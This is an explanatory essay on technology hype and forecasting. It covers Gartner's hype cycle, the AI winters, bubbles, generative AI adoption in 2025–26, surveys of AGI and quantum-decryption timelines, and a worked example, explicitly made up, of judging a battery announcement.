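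In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, The Economist (2024) estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to despondency to wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. If the other four in ten make up that fifth, then half of all breakthrough technologies enter the trough (0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5) and three in ten stay there. The remaining half never fall into it, and many of those become widely used without much drama.

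The Economist's figure of a fifth is not much support for the curve, because a rise, a fall and a second rise is an easy pattern to match. If a technology's news coverage in four successive periods were random, it would follow that pattern 21% of the time, since five of the 24 ways to order four different numbers do. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because The Economist also required wide adoption at the end, but a few matching curves are still weak evidence.

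Some of the support for the hype cycle comes from a misreading. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites an analysis of 151 technologies as showing that most go through all five stages. But the abstract of that analysis, *Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, 2020), describes ways of ranking technologies using Gartner's charts, not a test of the curve. Quantum computing ranked third, although nobody was using quantum computers for practical work in the years the analysis covers, 2008 to 2017, so a high rank can't mean that a technology completed the cycle.

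A little evidence supports the hype cycle. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) found a rough match between a model of hype-shaped curves and research on organic light-emitting diodes, which are used in many phone screens. But it noted that researchers had had little success verifying Gartner's cycle.

### Why the pattern seems familiar

Fenn has called the cycle "an observation", according to Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022). She says disappointment brings a backlash "until somebody gets it right, often Apple", and then everyone adopts the technology. This fits the smartphone but leaves out the technologies that nobody ever got right. Mullany thinks the cycle feels true because people are surrounded by successes, forget the failures, and remember past predictions as better than they were.

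The vertical axis is also a problem. Gartner now says that it measures expectations rather than visibility, but neither has an agreed unit, and different measures can peak years apart. Shares in the fuel-cell maker Ballard, for example, peaked three years before President Bush announced his hydrogen programme. In 2014 Gartner placed cloud computing in the trough (The Register, 2014), and a Gartner analyst told WHYY, in *Believe the hype*, that the firm saw "negative hype" about it. Amazon's revenue from cloud computing grew by almost half that year. Expectations may have fallen while sales rose, but a manager who took the trough as a sign of weak demand would have been badly wrong.

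A recovery in expectations doesn't prove that a technology has matured, either. In the toy model in the last section, expectations recovered only because performance kept rising. But Akiyama, Long and Yoshida argue in *Mirage of maturity* (2026) that social dynamics alone can produce the whole curve, including the recovery.

Technologies are also hard to track because they enter and leave the charts at different points in the cycle. Gerard points out that the smartphone first appeared in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment. Big data was heading for the trough in 2014 and was gone from the chart a year later. Gartner (2025) says it picks each year's emerging technologies from about 2,000 that it profiles. A technology that disappears may have failed, succeeded, changed its name or stopped interesting the analysts. A study would therefore underrate the cycle by counting every disappearance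 as a failure and overrate it by ignoring them all.

### Gartner's defence

Gartner calls the chart "an objective map" on its web page for *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024). The small print on the same page says Gartner's publications are opinions, which readers should not take as statements of fact.

Gartner's detailed guidance is a better defence of the hype cycle. It tells clients to use the chart alongside their own appetite for risk. It says that clients who can tolerate failures might buy early, more cautious ones should insist on a proper comparison of costs and benefits, and others should wait until someone else has shown that the technology is worth its cost. Gartner also accepts that some innovations "fall off along the way", and its analysts can label a technology "obsolete before plateau". None of the tests refutes the basic advice that publicity is a poor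 reason to buy something.

The chart is less useful for deciding what to do after a collapse. Suppose a company can spend $1 million on a technology in the trough and will get back $2 million if the technology recovers and nothing if it doesn't. If recovery were certain, the company would gain $1 million. At The Economist's odds of four in ten, it should expect to lose $200,000.

The timing is also too flexible to be of much help, because almost any history will fit if the cycle can take anything from a year or two to several decades. Gartner says a technology often takes three to five years to go through the cycle. Speech recognition already looked nearly mature on the first chart in 1995, but had only just reached the plateau in 2014. By contrast, Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Software Engineering, 2025* (2025) describes innovations moving through the cycle "at an unprecedented rate".

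### The AI winters

Expectations for artificial intelligence have collapsed at least twice, in periods known as AI winters. These are a good test of how such a collapse affects the work itself.

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of artificial intelligence by the mathematician James Lighthill. He found that no part of the field had had the impact its researchers promised. One of his main objections was the combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses between ten actions at each step has 100 possible plans of two steps but 10^20 plans of twenty steps, so a method that works on a toy problem can be hopeless on a real one. British funding for AI shrank until only a few universities, including Edinburgh, had substantial programmes. Geoffrey Hinton, who later helped to build AlexNet, was a doctoral student at Edinburgh at the time. He struggled to find work in Britain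 afterwards and moved to the United States.

American funding tightened for a different reason. In 1969 Congress required military research to have a direct military purpose, and the main funder of AI was DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. DARPA spent about $15 million over five years on programs to understand speech. In 1976 one of them, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, recognised sentences from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and met most of the agency's targets, but DARPA declined to pay for the next stage. Researchers at IBM and elsewhere carried on with statistical methods, which became the basis of commercial speech recognition.

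AI recovered in the early 1980s through expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The best known, XCON, helped the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation choose components for each order and reportedly saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. Other companies rushed to build their own, often on expensive computers designed for Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. At a conference in 1984, the AI researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned that excitement was out of control and that another winter would follow.

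It began three years later. Ordinary workstations had become as fast as Lisp machines and much cheaper, which destroyed the market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars. Expert systems were also costly to maintain. XCON grew to more than 10,000 rules, and engineers had to revise many of them each year as products changed. DARPA's new head of computing, who thought expert systems were little more than clever programming, cut the AI budget sharply.

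AI eventually recovered from this second winter, but expert systems did not. Neural networks, a minor part of the field in the early 1980s, took their place. A chart with a single line for "AI" would show a recovery, even though one method had faded and another had risen. Some researchers had also started calling their work "machine learning" or "knowledge-based systems" because the name "AI" put off funders.

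Useful work continued through both winters. Fukushima's network, LeCun's postcode reader and the LSTM all date from those years. Some funders were patient, such as the Canadian institute CIFAR, which supported Hinton for years when neural networks were unfashionable. The winters also didn't slow the improvement of computer chips, which other industries were paying for. Since the main differences between LeCun's networks and AlexNet were size, data and speed, more money for AI in 1990 might not have made deep learning arrive much sooner. But nobody knows how many students chose another subject because of the winters, or whether someone would have collected a dataset like ImageNet ten years earlier without them.

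### Do bubbles leave something useful behind?

The economist Carlota Perez is more optimistic about collapses. *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) describes five revolutions since the 1770s, based in turn on mechanised factories, railways, steel and electricity, cars and mass production, and information technology. In each one, investors first put money into the new technology, often far more than it can repay. A crash follows, but the infrastructure survives, and if governments adapt their institutions, a longer period of broad growth begins.

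Britain's railway mania is her best example. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, but by then the country had some 6,000 miles of track. Similarly, telecommunications companies laid so much optical fibre during the internet bubble of the late 1990s that most of it sat unused after the crash, and many of the companies went bankrupt. New owners bought the cables cheaply, and people later used them to watch videos.

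Perez expects many of the original investors to be ruined. Unlike Gartner, she does not predict whether a particular technology will recover.

Five revolutions are a small sample, and Perez chose their dates with hindsight. Nathan Rosenberg and Claudio Frischtak objected in 1984 that theories of long economic waves fail to explain why the waves recur at similar intervals. The latest revolution also fits the pattern awkwardly, because the internet bubble burst in 2000 but a financial crisis followed in 2008, and the broad growth that Perez hoped for has been slow to arrive. Nor can anybody say what else people would have built with the money invested during bubbles. Some railways of the 1840s duplicated each other, and a slower programme might have produced a better network.

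Perez's argument works best for things that last. A railway or a cable can still be useful if customers take a decade to arrive, but an AI chip may be out of date in about five years, and computing equipment often makes up more than half the cost of an AI data centre. If the AI boom ended in a crash, the buildings and power connections would probably be the most useful things left.

### Generative AI in 2025 and 2026

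Gartner placed generative AI at the peak of inflated expectations in 2023 and had moved it to the trough by the summer of 2025. Gartner reported that fewer than 30% of the AI leaders it surveyed said their chief executives were happy with the returns.

Journalists had announced generative AI's fall from favour a year earlier. Goldman (2024), in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*, wrote in August 2024 that it would be painful but not a bad thing. On 5 September, after Nvidia's shares dropped, Hiltzik (2024) argued in *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble* that companies that had bought AI for fear of missing out were finding it hard to use. A week later OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and scores on the Epoch index have since risen faster than before.

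Generative AI was also far too widely used to fit the usual description of the trough. In mid-2025 the Pew Research Center found that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, more than the roughly 30% that Linden and Fenn expected at the start of the plateau. Trying a free chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a company's procedures around one, so Gartner may have been right about its corporate clients. But the chart gives each technology only one position, and different groups were at very different stages of adopting generative AI.

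Talk of a bubble continued. *Towards a Socioeconomics of Hype* (2026), a sociological study, treats AI as a speculative bubble. An article in UnHerd argued that circular financing had hidden a lack of real demand. In circular financing, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips, so the chipmaker's sales grow without any new customer. The article also cited the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 as a sign that scaling no longer guaranteed improvement. That argument looks less convincing now, because the best models have continued to improve quickly.

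The claim about demand also looks weaker than it did. In *AI wasn't overhyped*, Benjamin Todd (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Circular deals could explain some of the chipmakers' sales, but they can't easily explain more than 100 million people paying for ChatGPT. However, both companies spend enormous sums on computing power, so their revenue doesn't show that they are profitable.

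There is less evidence of benefits to customers. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. This measure could miss gains, because a company whose savings had grown tenfold would still count once. If all the firms in an industry cut their costs and then their prices, their customers would benefit and profits might not change.

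National statistics ought to pick up such gains, but so far they show little. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imported equipment. Including spending that came from higher share prices, the figure is about 0.6%. He called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

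Shallow use may explain much of this. Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. If AI saved each daily user an hour in an eight-hour day, the savings would total 2% of all employees' working time. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.7% a year, which would be hard to distinguish from normal swings in productivity growth.

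AI shares could still crash without anything going wrong with the technology. If investors have paid for a fourfold rise in profits and profits only double, prices will fall. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between late 1999 and late 2001, while its annual sales almost doubled.

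## Can anyone tell in advance when a technology will arrive?

Forecasters have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Fusion researchers kept expecting a power plant too soon, while OpenAI's staff expected ChatGPT to attract far fewer users than it did. Artificial intelligence has the best record of forecasts to study, because people have been predicting its arrival since 1950 and some of the recent predictions are specific enough to score for accuracy.

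### Predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 predictions of when machines would match human intelligence. They reduced each prediction to a single date, using the midpoint of any range, and tested whether two popular jokes about such forecasts were true.

AI, like fusion, is jokingly said to be always about twenty years away, and 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) did put it 16 to 25 years ahead. A date in that range is soon enough to make the work seem important, but the forecaster may well have retired before anyone can check it. There was less support for another joke, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death.

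The paper's most striking claim was that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. That was a spreadsheet error, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The column that seemed to identify experts actually recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were therefore in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made a mistake, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field:

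| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AGI is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can. Specialists in AGI seem to expect it sooner than others do, though the groups compared are small. This doesn't show that the specialists know more, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

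### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys also reach researchers who would never publish a prediction. Donald Michie ran an early one in 1972, polling people at a lecture series in London. Most of them thought human-level AI would take at least 50 years, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

Larger surveys began in the 2010s. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports one from 2012–13, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers another from 2019. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023, the last with 2,778 respondents. All the surveys asked, with slightly different definitions, when machines would be able to do more or less everything people can.

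| Survey | Date by which respondents saw a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2019 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The date researchers forecast in the surveys hardly moved for six years, then moved 13 years closer in little more than a year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. Language models had been improving fairly smoothly, so researchers' expectations probably changed more than the pace of the technology did.

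The wording of the question mattered even more. In 2023 some respondents were asked for the probability that machines would outperform people at every task by certain years, and their answers put the 50% date 34 years away. Others were asked for the year in which that probability would reach a certain level, and their answers put the date only 17 years away. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116, although an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts add further uncertainty when they choose which curve to fit to each set and how to combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

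Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey of a panel, conducted in April and May 2026. It defined AGI more strictly, as a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, expected that agreement in 2050. Together, those answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The median year among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, was 2047.

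A median can also hide strong disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. The following year, OpenAI published its solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

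### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions about the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public far underestimated progress, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since advances they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

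In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by that September. He had also put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were even further off, giving a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of that kind.

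Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports more mixed results. It scored 421 volunteers' predictions for the end of 2025. The table shows some of their median forecasts beside those Todd scored.

| Measure | Forecast by | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Volunteers | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
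| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | Volunteers | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Volunteers | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem, end of 2025 | Volunteers | 2% | about 0.6% |

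The volunteers expected a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 than Todd later expected for the end of 2026. They were unusually confident about AI, and half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Their median forecast was 3.4 times that. The same growth from the true starting figure, about $6.4 billion, would have given $22 billion. They also underestimated growth, as revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year.

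Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether it would stay fast, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged exponential growth by expecting scores to rise by the same amount each year. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in one year, a steady exponential trend should take it to 8% the next, not 6%.

Other forecasters have had the same trouble. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, in 2026 and 33% by 2030. According to Todd, AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. The 2026 panel predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success. METR reported a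 model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

This is good evidence that most people underestimated AI in 2025 and 2026, but weaker evidence about who forecasts well. Anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate when progress is rapid. The earlier surveys show the opposite error. Grace and colleagues could compare forecasts for 18 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, with those from the 2016 survey, and by 2023 researchers had moved their dates later for 15 of them. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or GDP so far.

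### When will a quantum computer break encryption?

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organization that advises financial firms, has surveyed quantum specialists since 2019. Its *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary* defines the event being forecast as the arrival of a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048 in 24 hours. Respondents choose from ranges of probability, so *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) gives two averages for the chance of this happening within ten years. The "optimistic" average, based on the tops of the ranges, is about 34%, and the "pessimistic" one is about 19%.

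The optimistic figure has risen in every survey since 2022, but it should rise even if nobody changes their mind, because "within ten years" ends one year later each time. In 2022 the experts gave a 6% chance within five years and 27% within ten, so each extra year added about four percentage points. The last column below extrapolates at that rate.

| Survey | Ten-year period ends | Optimistic average | Expected if nobody had changed their mind |
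|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2032 | 27% | 27% |
| 2023 | 2033 | 31% | 31% |
| 2024 | 2034 | 34% | 35% |
| 2025 | 2035 | 49% | 40% |

By this rough calculation, the increases up to 2024 reflected only the passing of time. The 2025 survey, however, shows a real change. HSBC's *Increasing focus on quantum timelines demands a disciplined response* gives the survey's range as 28% to 49%, and *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, by Mosca and Piani, also reports that the experts think the timeline has accelerated.

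Only 26 experts answered, and a yearly survey goes out of date quickly. PostQuantum questions whether the survey can keep up in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026). The survey report is dated 9 March 2026, the same month that researchers lowered one estimate of the qubits needed to about 10,000. The survey's 24-hour limit also excludes some real threats. Gidney's design with under a million qubits would take up to a week, but a spy could wait that long. The people who wrote the report work for evolutionQ, which sells protection against quantum attacks, as Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses. They didn't choose the experts' answers, but they have a reason to stress the alarming ones.

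### Amara's law

Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, observed that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Supporters of Amara's law, as this is known, usually rely on examples. The roboticist Rodney Brooks cites GPS, whose first satellite went up in 1978. The American military nearly cancelled the programme several times in the 1980s, and now phones, ships and power grids depend on it.

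Examples like GPS can't establish a law, because they come from technologies that succeeded. People can't underestimate the long-run effects of a technology that fails. Amara also didn't say how long the short run is, so a supporter can decide afterward where it ends.

The AI forecasts allow a partial check of Amara's law, and the results are mixed. Researchers in 2016 seem to have been too optimistic about most of the 18 tasks, as the law predicts. But the volunteers' one-year revenue forecast was far too low, and so were most of the short-run forecasts that Todd scored. Amara's law is a useful reminder that a technology that disappoints early may still succeed, but the evidence for it as a general rule is mostly anecdotal.

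The accuracy of a forecast may depend more on the field than on how far ahead it looks. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought likely by 2000. In 2002 Richard Albright had a panel judge the list. The panel rated fewer than half of the predictions as correct and on time, but about 80% of those for computers and communications were correct.

### Why some dates are easier to predict

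Computers and communications had steady trends that a forecaster could extend. An experience curve gives a similar trend for costs, but only if output keeps growing. Suppose each doubling of cumulative output cuts a product's cost by 20%. Halving the cost then takes about 3.1 doublings, so cumulative output has to reach 8.6 times its current level. If cumulative output grows by 35% a year, that takes about seven years. If factories instead make a constant amount each year, equal to a tenth of everything made so far, it takes 76 years. The forecaster therefore has to predict demand as well as how much each doubling cuts the cost.

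Errors in cost forecasts are manageable. The forecasts that Nagy and colleagues tested were typically off by a factor of 1.5 after ten years. If a product's cost falls by 10% a year, an error of that size shifts the date when it reaches a given price by about four years.

A technology without a product has only technical measures, and people may not know how good it needs to be. The error in the date is

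years of error = log(error in the threshold) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Estimates of the qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell a thousandfold between 2012 and 2025. If the number of usable qubits doubled every two years, a thousandfold error in the estimate would shift the predicted date by 20 years. In fusion, by contrast, physicists know roughly what triple product they need, but the tokamak record dates from 1996, so they have no recent growth rate to extend.

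Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", which is progress through work and money, and "insight", which requires a new idea. Project managers predict grind fairly well, at least for projects they aren't working on themselves. Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859 that was still unproven when they wrote. They saw no good way to estimate when someone would prove it, and doubted that experts on human-level AI could do better without knowing which insights were missing.

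They also point out that experts learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right. People get that feedback when they forecast next year's test scores, but may never get it when they forecast the first fusion plant. Todd says his forecasts improved after he noticed his early mistakes. Fast feedback is a good reason to trust someone's short-range forecasts more, but not their date for AGI.

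### How to judge an announcement

Most readers don't need to forecast a date. They need to decide how much a new announcement should change their expectations, and six questions help with that:

- Which of the four curves moved: capability, usefulness, adoption or expectations?
- What is the baseline? It should be the best earlier result under the same conditions. Google's 10,000-year estimate for its 2019 sampling task assumed a poor way of using the supercomputer.
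- How many years ahead of the earlier trend is the result?
- How far away is the threshold for doing something useful, and how well does anyone know where it is?
- Who checked the result? Western physicists believed the Soviet tokamak results only after a British team had taken its own thermometer to Moscow.
- What remains to be done, and has anybody done it before?

These questions are easier to answer honestly if someone sets the test in advance. The defence agency DARPA does this in its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which aims to find out whether any company can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose results are worth more than the machine costs. A record number of qubits alone would not pass this test. Companies first describe the machine they want to build, then defend a detailed plan for developing it. Those that get through both stages must let a government team test their hardware.

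A plan can pass review long before the hardware works. In February 2025, DARPA picked Microsoft for the final phase of an earlier programme with a similar aim, and the company unveiled its disputed Majorana 1 chip.

Microsoft and Qolab, a start-up co-founded by the physicist John Martinis, have also proposed four conditions that a logical qubit should meet to count as scalable. Agreed conditions would be useful because laboratories use "logical qubit" to mean very different things, but both companies build quantum hardware and have an interest in which conditions are adopted.

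Even a test fixed in advance can fail if a company controls the measure. The 421 volunteers predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerously persuasive its models were. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025, so nobody could score the predictions.

### An invented battery

Suppose a start-up announces a battery that "makes electric airliners possible". Its cells store 480 watt-hours per kilogram, twice as much as those in a typical electric car. The company's shares rise 60% that day. All the figures here are made up.

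The car battery is the wrong baseline, because carmakers choose cells that are cheap and last for years. The best laboratory cell a year earlier stored 420 watt-hours per kilogram, and the record had been rising by 20 a year. The jump is therefore

(60 ÷ 20) − 1 = 2 years

That is a good result for a small company, though far from the ten years that AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity.

The airliner needs a battery pack that stores 600 watt-hours per kilogram. Casing and cooling add weight, so a pack stores only 75% as much per kilogram as its cells, and a pack made from the new cells would store 360. To reach 600, the cells would have to store 800, which would take another 16 years if they improve by 20 a year. If the new cell marks the start of a trend twice as fast, it would take eight. If engineers can design a lighter aircraft that needs a pack of only 500, it would take about nine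 years on the old trend and five on the faster one. We can't tell from one announcement which of these estimates is right.

The company tested a single cell in its own laboratory and charged it 40 times. An aircraft making four trips a day would need 40 charges in ten days. Nobody knows yet whether the cell would survive 1,000 charges, what it would cost to make in a factory, or whether regulators would allow it on passenger aircraft.

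If the measurement is right, capability advanced by about two years. Expectations changed a great deal, but usefulness and adoption didn't change. A sceptical investor could ask the company to send ten cells to an independent laboratory, and agree beforehand on how much capacity the cells must retain after 1,000 charges.
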